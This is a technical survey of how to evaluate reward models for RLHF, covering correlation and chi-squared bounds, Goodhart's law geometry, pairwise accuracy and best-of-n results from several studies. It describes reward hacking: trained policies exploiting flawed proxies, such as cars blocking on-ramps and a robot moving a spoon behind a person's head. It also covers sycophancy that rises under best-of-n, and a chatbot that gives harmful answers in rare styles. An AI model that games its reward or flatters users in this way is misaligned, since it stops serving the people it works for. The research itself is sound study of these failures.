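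Training on a reward model with a correlation of 1 also achieves roughly the largest gain that any method can. *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (2026) derives a ceiling of $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\text{KL}}$ on the gain for rewards whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's, where $\sigma$ is now that normal distribution's standard deviation. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) points out that no algorithm can exceed this ceiling, though heavier tails can raise it. For normally distributed rewards, the correlation is therefore the share of the possible gain that training on the reward model achieves, and this is exact at every KL if the learned and true rewards are jointly normal.

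The same calculation gives a regret of about $(1-\rho)\,\sigma\sqrt{2\,\text{KL}}$ for a policy trained on the learned reward, compared with one trained on the true reward that has moved equally far. *Steered Not Stirred* (Sargood, Gallup and colleagues, 2026) fixes $\beta$ instead of the distance and finds that the distance between the two tilted policies is about $\beta^2/2$ times the variance of $r-\hat r$. With $\beta$ fixed, the scale of the scores matters again, and the reward model's squared error becomes more informative than its correlation.

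Shapira and colleagues tested the covariance argument on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. Their derivation applies to any measurable trait of the output, not only true reward. They took questions on which the user suggests a wrong answer and generated 128 replies to each, half agreeing with the user and half correcting them. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score, so agreement and score had a positive covariance. Best-of-n made replies more sycophantic on those prompts as $n$ grew, and less sycophantic on the others. They had measured this score gap on replies from a different model than the one used for best-of-n, so the prediction held across at least that change. They tested only the direction of the shift, not whether its size was proportional to the covariance.

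### Which correlation to measure

The derivation is for a single prompt. Over many prompts, the gain is $\beta$ times the average of the covariances within each prompt. Differences between prompts don't affect the gain because the policy doesn't choose the prompt. The formula for the gain still holds if $\rho$ and $\sigma$ are computed from rewards centred within each prompt, as in the remedy for arbitrary prompt constants.

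A pooled correlation can therefore understate or overstate how much training on a reward model would gain. The reward model with three shifted prompts had a pooled correlation of 0.32, but its centred correlation was 1, and training on it would gain as much as training on the true reward. For an overstatement, suppose that prompts differ in difficulty, so that their average true rewards have a standard deviation of 2, while the true rewards of answers to the same prompt have a standard deviation of 1. A reward model that has learned to recognise easy prompts, and gives every answer its prompt's average, has a pooled correlation of $2/\sqrt5$, or 0.89, with the true reward. Training on it changes nothing, because all answers to a prompt get the same score.

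The answers must also come from the policy at the start of training. Many test sets contain answers from other models, often chosen so that one is clearly better than another. The covariance on such answers can be large even if the reward model can't tell the policy's own answers apart.

Pearson correlation, not Spearman, predicts how much a policy gains early in training, because the tilt depends on the size of the gaps between scores. The ten answers with stretched scores in the previous section had a Pearson correlation of 0.57 despite being ranked perfectly. If a policy starts by giving each answer equally often, training on those scores at first improves the true reward by only 57% as much as training on the true reward would for the same KL, because nearly all of the tilt goes to the best answer. With enough training, however, both rewards lead to a policy that always gives the best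 answer, so the correlation can be a poor guide to the final result.

### How the correlation changes during training

The covariance formula holds throughout training, as long as the covariance is taken under the current policy. The total gain is the sum of these covariances over training, and they can change a lot.

Suppose an agent chooses between job A, job B and idling. The true rewards are 1, 2 and 0, and the learned rewards are 2, 1 and 0. If the agent starts by choosing each equally often, the correlation is 0.5, which is positive only because both rewards rank idling last. As $\beta$ increases, the agent idles less and its average true reward rises from 1 to a peak of 1.15 at $\beta\approx1$. By then it idles only 9% of the time, so it has little left to gain from idling less. Further training mainly replaces job B with job A, and on these two jobs alone the correlation is -1. The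 average true reward therefore falls back towards 1, its starting value.

The correlation can also improve during training. When 1% of answers were good and the two groups' average scores lay two standard deviations apart, the correlation was only 0.20. A tilt multiplies the odds of a good answer by $e^{2\beta}$, so at $\beta=2.3$, where the KL is 4.3, half of the answers are good and the correlation under the new policy is 0.71. Extrapolating from the starting correlation would have predicted only 7% good answers. The tilt calculation optimistically assumes that scores stay normally distributed far beyond the range that the starting policy usually produces. Even so, a low correlation caused only by the rarity of good answers is no reason to reject a reward model for training.

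Best-of-n behaves similarly. Shapira and colleagues show that its gain is exactly

$$n\,\text{Cov}_{\pi_0}\big(r,\;U^{n-1}\big)$$

where $U$ is the share of the starting policy's answers that score no higher than the given one. For $n=2$, this is twice the covariance between the true reward and the score's percentile, so the whole range of answers counts. For $n=100$, an answer at the 99th percentile has a weight of 0.37 and one at the 90th a weight of 0.00003. A correlation over all answers then says next to nothing about the few that matter.

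At the highest scores, the outcome depends on what kind of errors the reward model makes. *Whether or Where?* (2026) treats the score as the true reward plus an independent error, and considers the expected true reward at a given score. If the errors are normally distributed, the expected true reward always rises with the score, however large the errors are. With heavier-tailed errors it can fall, because an extremely high score is then more likely to come from a huge error on a bad answer than from a moderate error on a good one. This can happen with one reward model and not with another that has the same correlation.

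### Correlated proxies

Since correlation depends so much on the policy, one option is to define it relative to a base policy and then ask how far training can safely move away from that policy. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) take this approach in *Correlated Proxies*. They call a learned or hand-written reward a correlated proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. They define reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy.

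In their traffic simulation, a few autonomous cars drive among human drivers. The true reward is the negative of total commute time, and the proxy is average speed. The two correlate for ordinary human driving. But the autonomous cars can raise average speed the most by blocking the on-ramps, so that highway traffic flows freely while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

The definition is lenient in two ways. Any positive correlation qualifies, even 0.01, and a policy that achieves a tiny fraction of the possible improvement doesn't count as hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues made it lenient because an earlier, stricter definition by Skalse and colleagues admitted almost no proxy except a rescaled copy of the true reward.

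Their main theorem gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. It uses a policy's occupancy measure, $\mu_\pi(s,a)$, which is the share of its time (with later steps discounted) that the policy spends taking action $a$ in state $s$. With $G$ now standing for the average reward over that distribution,

$$\frac{G_R(\pi)-G_R(\pi_0)}{\sigma} \;\ge\; \frac1\rho\left(\frac{G_{\hat R}(\pi)-G_{\hat R}(\pi_0)}{\hat\sigma}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

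The chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2$, is another measure of how far the policy has moved:

$$\chi^2 = \mathbb E_{\mu_\pi}\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\pi_0}(s,a)}-1\right]$$

KL averages the logarithm of the same ratio. If the new policy takes an action 1,000 times as often as the base policy, that action counts as 6.9 in the KL average and 999 in the chi-squared average.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, prove a tighter bound, and a short argument shows why it holds. Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy. The true reward is then $\rho$ times the proxy plus $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times an error that is uncorrelated with the proxy. If training raises the average proxy reward to $m$, the first part contributes $\rho m$. The correlation puts no direct limit on the error outside the base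 policy's usual behaviour, but the average error can't fall below $-\sqrt{\chi^2-m^2}$ when the policy has moved by $\chi^2$. Therefore

$$\frac{G_R(\pi)-G_R(\pi_0)}{\sigma} \;\ge\; \rho\,m-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-m^2}$$

For a small tilt, the second term shrinks faster than the first, so the covariance prediction remains. Both bounds become positive when $m$ exceeds $\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}$. Since $m$ cannot exceed $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, a correlation of 0.9 guarantees an improvement only if the policy achieves at least 44% of the largest proxy gain possible for its distance. At a correlation of 0.5, it needs 87%.

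An example shows how much the choice of distance matters. Suppose the starting policy's outputs have normally distributed true rewards with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward model scores them perfectly except for one kind of output, which makes up one in 10,000 and has a true reward of -3 but gets a score of 10. The correlation is 0.99. A test set of 1,000 outputs would probably contain none of the flawed kind and show a perfect correlation.

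| $\beta$ | Share of flawed outputs | KL | $\chi^2$ | Gain predicted by correlation | Lower bound (Laidlaw and colleagues) | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.07% | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 3% | 0.33 | 11 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 4.8 | 3,271 | 3.07 | -1.29 | -1.29 |

The prediction from the correlation is right at $\beta=0.2$ but off by more than four standard deviations at $\beta=1$, where more than half of the outputs are flawed. As the share of flawed outputs grows, the chi-squared divergence rises steeply but KL does not. The lower bound is close to the actual gain because the example is nearly the worst case, with all the error concentrated in one rare kind of output. When errors are spread more evenly, the bound can be far below the actual gain.

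Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties based on these distances in five tasks: the traffic simulation, setting lockdown rules in a simulated pandemic, giving insulin to simulated diabetes patients, RLHF with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward, and a toy grid in which a robot waters tomatoes. In all five, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy. The table gives the median true reward over five runs.

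| Task | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, KL penalty on actions | Proxy, $\chi^2$ penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | -2.28 | -57.38 | -1.33 | -1.15 | -0.93 |
| Pandemic | -12.26 | -29.57 | -12.20 | -11.17 | -2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | -72.6 | -599.0 | -73.4 | -47.6 | -43.4 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |
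| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

All of these proxies correlated positively with the true reward on ordinary behaviour, but training on any of them without a penalty made the policy worse than the base policy. In the traffic task, the loss was 25-fold.

With a penalty, the same proxies became useful, but the usual penalty on actions failed in the glucose task. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the base policy's actions, but the patient's glucose can gradually drift far outside the healthy range. The occupancy measure includes the states that the policy reaches, so a penalty on it prevents this drift. For a language model that gives a single answer, penalties on actions and on occupancy are equivalent. In that setting, the advantage of chi-squared over KL was only 0.13, less than the variation between runs with the KL penalty. Chi-squared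 was also not always better, since a KL penalty on the states visited gave the best result in the pandemic task, -10.24.

These results are somewhat optimistic, because the table reports the best penalty strength for each method, and finding it requires the true reward. The theorem recommends a strength of $\hat\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, but this depends on the correlation, which nobody knows without true rewards from the base policy. Liu and colleagues avoid using the true reward by training against the worst true reward consistent with an assumed correlation. They choose this correlation by searching over several values, and concede that there is no principled method for picking it. Their policies had better worst-case returns than those of Laidlaw and colleagues. They also found that policies trained with the earlier method sometimes visited states that the base policy never reaches, where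 neither bound applies. This happened partly because the earlier method estimates the distance with a second neural network, which had not been trained enough.

### Low test error and high regret

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang et al., 2025) shows that improving a reward model until its test error is small enough would, in principle, rule out rare flaws like the one in the example, but that this is nearly useless in practice.

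They measure error as the average absolute difference between the learned and true rewards over the training data distribution $D$, divided by the range of the true reward. Regret is also on a scale from 0 to 1, where the worst possible policy has a regret of 1. They call $D$ safe, for an error $\epsilon$ and a regret $L$, if every reward model with an error of at most $\epsilon$ leads to a policy with a regret below $L$.

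The good news is that any $D$ that covers every possible step is safe if $\epsilon$ is small enough. It is sufficient that

$$\epsilon < \frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{\text{range of } G_R}{\text{range of } R}\cdot\min_{s,a}D(s,a)\cdot L$$

and no condition of this form could be more than $\sqrt2$ times as generous. The trouble is the minimum of $D$, the probability of the rarest step in the data. The first two factors together are at most $1/\sqrt2$. With a million possible steps, all equally common in the data, keeping regret below 10% requires an error below about 0.00000007. For a language model, which has vastly more possible answers, the requirement is hopeless.

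Suppose instead that the tolerated error is fixed at 1%. If a bad policy's steps make up less than 1% of the data, a reward model can stay within the limit and still make that policy look best by giving those steps a very high reward and being accurate everywhere else. If there are 100 bad policies with no steps in common, every data distribution is unsafe, because none can include enough steps from all of them.

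Lukas Fluri gives the example of a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. Its developers train the reward model to penalise harmful answers, but a harmful answer can be written in many styles, such as in another language or with a cat emoji in place of every space. Some of these styles will be almost absent from the data, so a reward model can score harmful answers in one of them highly with hardly any effect on its test error. Training the chatbot with that reward model can then lead it to give harmful answers in that style. Gleave and colleagues built a maze reward called Mirage that misleads training in a similar way.

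A penalty for moving away from a reference policy doesn't remove the problem. With a low enough error, the penalised policy is guaranteed to have less regret than the reference policy, unless the reference policy is already the best choice under the penalised true reward. But for any fixed error and penalty strength, a data distribution is unsafe if the probability it gives to the steps of some worst possible policy is below a threshold that depends on the penalty.

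These theorems prove that a harmful reward model with a low test error exists, but they don't show whether training would ever produce it. Fluri and colleagues treat the learning algorithm as a black box, and Lukas Fluri acknowledges that deep learning usually does better than the worst case and that nobody yet knows how many real failures have this cause. The theorems also apply only to a single, fixed data distribution. Developers change that distribution when they collect new labels on the trained policy's outputs, and they would notice the cat emojis in those outputs.

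The theorems show that low test error alone does not guarantee low regret. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) expresses the loss from training on the learned reward as a covariance between the true reward and the reward model's error. It bounds that covariance by the prediction error times a factor for how much more common outputs become under the trained policy, so an evaluator needs both quantities to compute the bound.

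### The geometry of Goodhart's law

When people cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, they have in mind a true reward that rises first and falls later. Neither the bounds nor the theorems require this. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the pattern geometrically.

A policy can be represented by its occupancy measure, a point whose coordinates are the frequencies of each possible step. The points for all possible policies form a polytope, a shape with flat sides, whose corners are policies that never act at random. The return is a linear function on this shape, so every reward function corresponds to a direction, and training on it means moving as far as possible in that direction. The angle $\theta$ between the directions of two reward functions measures how similar they are, after a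 projection removes the parts that don't affect the ranking of policies. In a one-step problem, the cosine of $\theta$ is the Pearson correlation between the two rewards with every action weighted equally.

Inside the polytope, a policy can move straight in the direction of the learned reward. As long as the angle between the learned and true rewards is below 90 degrees, the true reward rises too. Eventually the policy reaches a side, where some action's frequency has dropped to zero, and it can only slide along that side. Moving in this new direction may lower the true reward, and the same risk arises at each further side, where the direction changes again.

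The agent with two jobs shows this in the smallest possible case. Its policies form a triangle, with a corner for each of the three actions, and the angle between the rewards is 60 degrees. Starting from the centre, the agent moves straight towards less idling and more of job A, and its true reward rises from 1 to 1.33. There it reaches the side where it never idles. Sliding along this side towards job A brings the true reward back down to 1. (The tilted policy takes a smoother path, which is why its peak was lower.)

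To see how common such drops are, Karwowski and colleagues generated small grid worlds, random environments and trees, and drew pairs of random reward functions for them. They mixed each pair in different proportions to get learned rewards at various angles from the true one. True reward dropped as optimisation increased in 19.3% of 30,400 cases, and smaller angles made a drop less likely. The 19.3% is evidence that the effect is common in general, but it doesn't estimate how often RLHF will go wrong, because random rewards are quite unlike the errors of a trained reward model.

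The geometry also leads to a rule for stopping. Suppose that an evaluator knows that the angle is at most $\theta$. Training should stop at the first policy $\pi_i$ for which the next step would give

$$\frac{G_{\hat R}(\pi_{i+1})-G_{\hat R}(\pi_i)}{\|\mu_{i+1}-\mu_i\|} < \sin\theta\;\|M\hat R\|$$

where $\mu_i$ is the unnormalised occupancy measure of $\pi_i$ and $M\hat R$ is the projected learned reward. The left side is the learned return gained per unit of distance. Once it falls below the threshold, there is some true reward within the permitted angle that would decrease. If $\cos\theta$ is the correlation, then $\sin\theta$ is $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, the same factor that sets the penalty in *Correlated Proxies*. With a correlation of 0.9, training has to stop when the learned return rises at less than 44% of its initial rate, and with 0.5, at less than 87%. The agent with two jobs would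 stop on reaching the side of the triangle, since its rate there drops to half. That is the best point on its path, although always doing job B would earn 2.

In the experiments, the rule prevented every drop, but it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. It has to prevent a drop for every possible true reward within the angle, so it often stops while the actual true reward is still rising. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the rule only where avoiding a drop is essential.

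Readers raised two objections in the comments on *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, a blog post about the paper. John Wentworth argued that Goodhart's law is about generalisation rather than approximation. If the learned reward is everywhere within $\epsilon$ of the true one, optimising it loses at most $2\epsilon$. He said real failures come from situations where the proxy isn't even roughly right, such as people farming snakes to collect a bounty on dead ones. The second objection, which one of the paper's contributors accepted, was that the angle weights all steps equally, whereas people judge a proxy on the few steps that a current policy takes. Two rewards can look close on those steps and be far apart in angle. The theory therefore avoids Wentworth's objection, but only by requiring the angle, which is much harder to obtain than an ordinary correlation.

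The second objection was that the rule would stop training too early to be useful. In the game Mario, moving right at first makes Mario more likely to fall into a pit, so the rule would have to allow for a true reward that favours falling into pits. Another commenter replied that a bound on the angle rules out true rewards so opposed to the proxy, but admitted having no good way to find one. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from an expensive source of true rewards, such as expert judgement.

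### Accurate reward models that trained bad policies

The clearest experimental evidence is older and comes from small reward networks in simulated robot tasks. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons for three tasks, in which a robot arm had to reach a target, feed a person with a spoon, or scratch an itch on a person's arm. They tested each reward model on new comparisons of the same kind, then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

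| Task | Test accuracy | True return, trained on learned reward | True return, trained on true reward | Success rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | -42.7 | -5.6 | 10% and 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | -27.4 | 128.9 | 60% and 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | -47.2 | 248.4 | 1% and 97% |

In each task, the learned reward gave a higher return to the bad policy than to the good one, so training had succeeded in optimising the policies for the learned reward.

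In the feeding task, the reward model had learned the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth instead of the distance. In nearly all the training data, the spoon approached from the front, where the two measures agree. The trained policy moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. In the reaching task, speed correlated slightly with reward in the training data, and the robot learned to fold its arm and spin very fast. The reward model could distinguish a folded arm from a successful reach with high accuracy, but its training data contained hardly any fast spinning.

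Tien and colleagues call this causal confusion, meaning that the reward model relies on features that accompany good behaviour without making it good. In the reaching task, removing such features from the reward model's input greatly improved the policy. Higher validation accuracy didn't reliably improve the policy. With noisy preference labels, some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse policies than others trained on less data with 98.5% accuracy.

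They also tried a penalty on KL divergence from the reward model's training data, and the policies got even worse. Like Laidlaw and colleagues, they estimated the distance with a second network, and they concluded that the policy had exploited that network's errors too. The lower bounds assume the correct distance, so this result doesn't contradict them. But an evaluator shouldn't count on a penalty to make up for a faulty reward model without checking the resulting policy.

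The 2024 robot study, *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations*, compared several ways of learning a reward from videos. The task was to push three blocks into a zone, and the rewards had to transfer to a robot whose shape was not in the training videos. The researchers measured how well each learned reward ranked 400 held-out runs, then trained policies on that reward with five random seeds.

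One method, XIRL, learns to align videos in time and rewards the robot for getting closer to the final frame. When XIRL was trained on a mixture of good and bad demonstrations, its reward had a Kendall's correlation of 0.61 with the true returns and a pairwise accuracy of 75%. A simple classifier of goal images did about equally well, at 0.61 and 76%. A third method, which sorted the demonstrations by quality before aligning them, scored lower, at 0.52 and 71%. Yet policies trained on this third reward did far better than those trained on the other two. The policy trained with XIRL on mixed data couldn't bring even one block close to the zone.

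Ranking the rewards by correlation also gave the wrong order at the top. A reward learned from pairwise preferences had the highest rank correlation, 0.80. Its policies did well, but not as well as those from XIRL trained only on successful demonstrations, which had a correlation of 0.78. The difference between the two correlations is too small to mean much by itself.

This is partly because the study ranked whole runs by their total reward, whereas a policy learns from the reward at each step. XIRL on mixed data gave a burst of reward at the end of a failed run, probably because it had aligned the last frames of failures with those of successes. The preference-based reward rose clearly whenever blocks entered the zone, but gave little guidance in between. Policies trained on it learned to push as many blocks as possible in one go and had little incentive to return for the rest.

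## Measuring ranking directly: pairwise accuracy, rank correlation and best-of-n

Pairwise accuracy, the share of answer pairs that a reward model puts in the right order, directly measures how well the model tells better answers from worse ones. If both answers in each pair respond to the same prompt, it isn't affected by stretched scores, rare good answers or constants added to all of a prompt's scores. In experiments so far, it has predicted best-of-n results fairly well, but the results of policy training much less reliably.

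### Comparing answers within a prompt

When each output gets a single score, as in most language model work, the procedure has five steps:

1. Choose prompts like those the system will face.
2. Draw several answers to each prompt, preferably from the policy that the reward model will select from or train.
3. Find the true reward of each answer, using an automatic checker, careful human grading or a stand-in reward model.
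4. Score each answer with the reward model and work out, for each prompt, the share of pairs in the right order.
5. Average these shares over the prompts.

The standard error should come from the spread between prompts, not from the total number of pairs. Five answers to a prompt make ten pairs, but each answer appears in four of them, so one badly misjudged answer can make four pairs wrong. To compare two reward models, it is best to score the same answers with both and average the difference for each prompt.

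Kendall's correlation, usually written $\tau$ (tau), contains the same information as pairwise accuracy. If $C$ pairs are in the right order, $D$ are in the wrong order and there are no ties, then

$$\text{acc} = \frac{C}{C+D}, \qquad \tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \text{acc} = \frac{1+\tau}{2}$$

For the four answers in the first section, the accuracy of 0.83 corresponds to the tau of 0.67. The relation is linear, so it also holds for averages over prompts. The two measures therefore always rank reward models the same way, and reporting both is redundant.

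This is true only if both measures use the same pairs. *Rewarding DINO* reports accuracy on pairs that can come from different robot runs, but computes tau only on consecutive observations within a run. Rewards for consecutive observations are much closer together, so tau is a harder test and can't be converted into the reported accuracy.

### What to do with ties

Ties are common when the true reward is coarse. In *Ties Matter*, Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) studied automatic measures of translation quality, which have the same problem as reward models. In one of their data sets, 53% of translation pairs had equal human scores, mostly because neither translation contained an error.

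They give an example with six outputs whose true rewards are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. Model X scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, and model Y scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Which model is better depends on the treatment of ties:

| Measure | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, leaving out pairs with equal true rewards | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Kendall's tau with the usual correction for ties | 0.78 | 0.77 |
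| Accuracy with credit for predicting ties | 0.93 | 0.60 |

Deutsch and colleagues recommend the last measure, which counts a pair as right if the model orders it correctly or correctly gives both outputs the same score. That makes sense for judging translations, but for best-of-n it is better to leave out the tied pairs. Model Y picks the best of the six outputs and model X doesn't, and preferring one of two equally good answers does no harm.

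A large score gap between two equally good answers can do harm in training, because it pushes the policy towards one of them for no reason. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests for this with questions that have many right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". It checks whether every right answer scores above every wrong one, and whether the gap between the right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones.

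Most reward models almost never produce exact ties because their scores have many decimal places, so they would do badly on a measure that gives credit for ties. Deutsch and colleagues therefore treat small score gaps as ties and choose the cut-off that gives the best result. Language models that rate answers from 1 to 10, by contrast, often produce ties. If two answers have different true rewards but the same score, the pair should count as half right, because breaking the tie at random would pick the better answer half the time.

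An evaluator should also report how many prompts went into an average. If all the scores for a prompt are equal, most versions of tau are undefined, and software often drops the prompt without warning. When Deutsch and colleagues rounded one measure's scores into a few buckets, many of the hardest cases dropped out and the measure's average tau rose by a wide margin.

### Near-ties and the size of the gap

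Pairwise accuracy depends heavily on how close the two answers in each pair are in true reward. A reward model may correctly order nearly all pairs with a large gap but do little better than chance on close ones, so two tests with different mixes of gaps can give very different accuracies for the same model. It helps to report accuracy separately for small, medium and large gaps.

The labels are also least reliable for close pairs. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with over 18,000 pairs, used GPT-4 to grade the answers and kept only pairs whose grades were fairly close. When people judged a sample of these pairs, they agreed with GPT-4 on 75% of the helpfulness pairs. Even an excellent reward model would score well below 100% on labels like these.

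If the sizes of the true gaps are trustworthy, each pair can be weighted by its gap, so that confusing a good answer with a terrible one counts for more than confusing two good ones:

$$\text{acc}_w = \frac{\sum |\Delta r|\;\mathbb 1[\text{right order}]}{\sum |\Delta r|}$$

Here $\Delta r$ is the difference in true reward, and the indicator is 1 for a correctly ordered pair and 0 otherwise. Compared with picking at random, choosing the better answer of a pair gains half the gap in true reward, and choosing the worse one loses half. Best-of-two selection with the reward model therefore achieves a fraction $2\,\text{acc}_w-1$ of the gain from perfect selection.

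For the four answers, the gaps add up to 32 and the one misordered pair has a gap of 2, so the weighted accuracy is 0.94. Best-of-two achieves 88% of the possible gain. The unweighted accuracy is lower, at 0.83, because it counts this small mistake as much as any other.

Weighting pairs by label certainty is less promising. Zhou and colleagues took 20 votes on each pair from two large language models and gave more weight to pairs with clear majorities, but the benchmark predicted best-of-n results no better. They suspect the weighting mainly favoured easy pairs.

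### Testing only the top choice

Best-of-n uses only the highest-scoring answer, so a test can check only that answer. In the strictest version, a reward model gets a point for a prompt only if it scores the one good answer in a list above all the bad ones. This is harder than judging pairs. On the helpfulness part of *RMB*, GPT-4o ordered 81.5% of pairs correctly but chose the right answer in only 63.9% of the lists.

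If the true reward is finely graded, it is more informative to measure how much of the possible improvement the choice achieves:

$$\frac{r(\text{chosen answer})-\bar r}{r(\text{best answer})-\bar r}$$

This distinguishes a reward model that picks the second-best answer from one that picks the worst, which the strict version does not.

A single set of $N$ scored answers is enough to estimate the result for every smaller number of draws. If we take $K$ of them at random, the answer with the $j$-th highest score becomes the choice with probability

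$$\binom{N-j}{K-1}\Big/\binom{N}{K}$$

With the four answers and $K=2$, the model chooses A half the time, C a third of the time and B a sixth of the time. The expected true reward is 8.33, compared with 6 for a random answer and 8.67 for always choosing the better of the two.

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, plot such curves for up to 32 answers. If a curve turns down, having more answers to choose from makes the chosen one worse, because the highest scores go to flawed answers. This happened with many reward models on a set of programming problems. Some were also bad at ordering pairs on those problems. One with 340 billion parameters put the correct program first in only 49% of pairs.

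Testing only the top choice is noisy, because five answers provide ten comparisons but only one top choice. Accuracy over all pairs is therefore the better default. Testing the top choice separately is worthwhile when the system will use best-of-n with a known $n$, or when the highest-scoring answers may be the flawed ones.

### How well accuracy predicted regret

To test how well accuracy predicts results, researchers need many reward models, the policies obtained with each and a true reward. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on the same data with different shares of the labels flipped. Each model in turn served as the true reward while the other nine served as learned rewards, giving 90 combinations.

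They used every reward model in two ways, starting from the same language model with 8 billion parameters. One was best-of-n with 1,280 answers per prompt. The other was PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, without any penalty for moving away from the starting policy. They then calculated how much of the possible gain each learned reward had achieved:

$$\frac{G_r(\pi_{\hat r})-G_r(\pi_0)}{G_r(\pi_r)-G_r(\pi_0)}$$

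One minus this ratio is the regret as a share of the possible gain. The prompts came from RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark for reward models, which has one preferred and one rejected answer for each prompt.

Accuracy on RewardBench had a Spearman correlation of 0.75 with the share of the gain that best-of-n achieved and 0.61 with the share that PPO achieved. Wen and colleagues call the link weak. That seems harsh for 0.75, but reward models with similar accuracy often led to quite different results. Choosing the most accurate of the nine reward models typically gave roughly the second-best PPO policy.

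They also drew five answers per prompt and compared several measures, each computed within prompts. The table gives the Spearman correlation of each measure with the share of the gain.

| Measure | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, one pair per prompt | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Accuracy, five answers per prompt | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.66 | 0.68 |
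| Pearson correlation | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Share of possible gain in best-of-five | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Calibration error | 0.17 | 0.06 |

Apart from calibration error, the choice of measure hardly mattered. Kendall's tau and accuracy should give the same result when there are no ties, so the small difference between them is probably not meaningful. Pearson correlation did as well as the others, but the test favoured it. It was computed within prompts, which removes the prompt constants. The ten reward models also shared a base model and a training method, including a term that kept scores close to zero, so they probably spaced their scores in similar ways.

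More answers per prompt improved the prediction only slightly on average, but made it more consistent. The standard deviation of the best-of-n correlation across test sets fell from 0.039 with one pair of answers per prompt to 0.015 with five answers per prompt. Part of this advantage comes from having a larger test, but for a fixed total number of answers, adding answers per prompt was still generally better than adding prompts. Ten answers make five pairs when spread over five prompts and 20 pairs when spread over two. When the number of human comparisons was the limit, the extra answers helped somewhat for best-of-n and not noticeably for PPO.

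According to the theory of small policy changes, the test answers should come from the policy being optimised. Wen and colleagues found mixed support for this. They generated test answers with four language models. Answers from the model being optimised predicted PPO results best (0.65) and best-of-n results worst (0.64), but the differences between models were small compared with the variation between test sets. PPO without a penalty can move far from its starting policy, so answers from that policy may soon be out of date. Flipping labels at random may also produce similar errors on any model's answers.

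The quality of the answers mattered more. For PPO, pairs of a very good and a middling answer were the most informative, presumably because training moves the policy towards very good answers. For best-of-n, pairs of a middling and a poor answer were more informative. The type of prompt also mattered. Accuracy on maths prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with best-of-n results on maths, while accuracy on the other types of prompt had a correlation of at most 0.34.

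Wen and colleagues also work out what accuracy should predict if each score is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. They solve the resulting integral numerically, but it has a simple form:

$$\text{acc} = \frac12+\frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}$$

Here $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation within a prompt. Under these assumptions, $\rho^2$ is the fraction of any rise in the score that is a real improvement, and an accuracy of 75% corresponds to a correlation of 0.71, so half of the rise is real. At 85% accuracy, the correlation is 0.89 and 79% of the rise is real.

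The actual reward models often departed from this. When the model trained on unflipped labels served as the true reward, optimising against the others for longer hardly ever reduced the true reward. When the true reward was instead a model trained with 15% of its labels flipped, it eventually fell for nearly all of the others, including some with similar accuracy. The cause wasn't independent normal noise, and it didn't show up in the models' accuracy.

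### Whether to add calibration or log-loss

A reward model is calibrated if the Bradley-Terry probabilities computed from its score gaps match how often it ranks pairs correctly. To measure calibration error, Wen and colleagues group pairs by the size of the score gap and average the difference between predicted and actual accuracy, weighting each group by its number of pairs.

The near-zero correlations in the table are not very surprising, because calibration doesn't determine how well a reward model ranks answers. A model that gives every answer the same score predicts 50% for each pair and is right half the time when ties are broken at random, so it is perfectly calibrated but useless for ranking. Conversely, multiplying all of an excellent reward model's scores by ten ruins its calibration but doesn't change which answers best-of-n selects.

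Log-loss, the quantity that Bradley-Terry training minimises, combines order and calibration in one number. It penalises a model that gives every response the same score, but it also depends on the scale of the scores. To compare reward models fairly, an evaluator can first use separate pairs to fit a multiplier for each model's scores.

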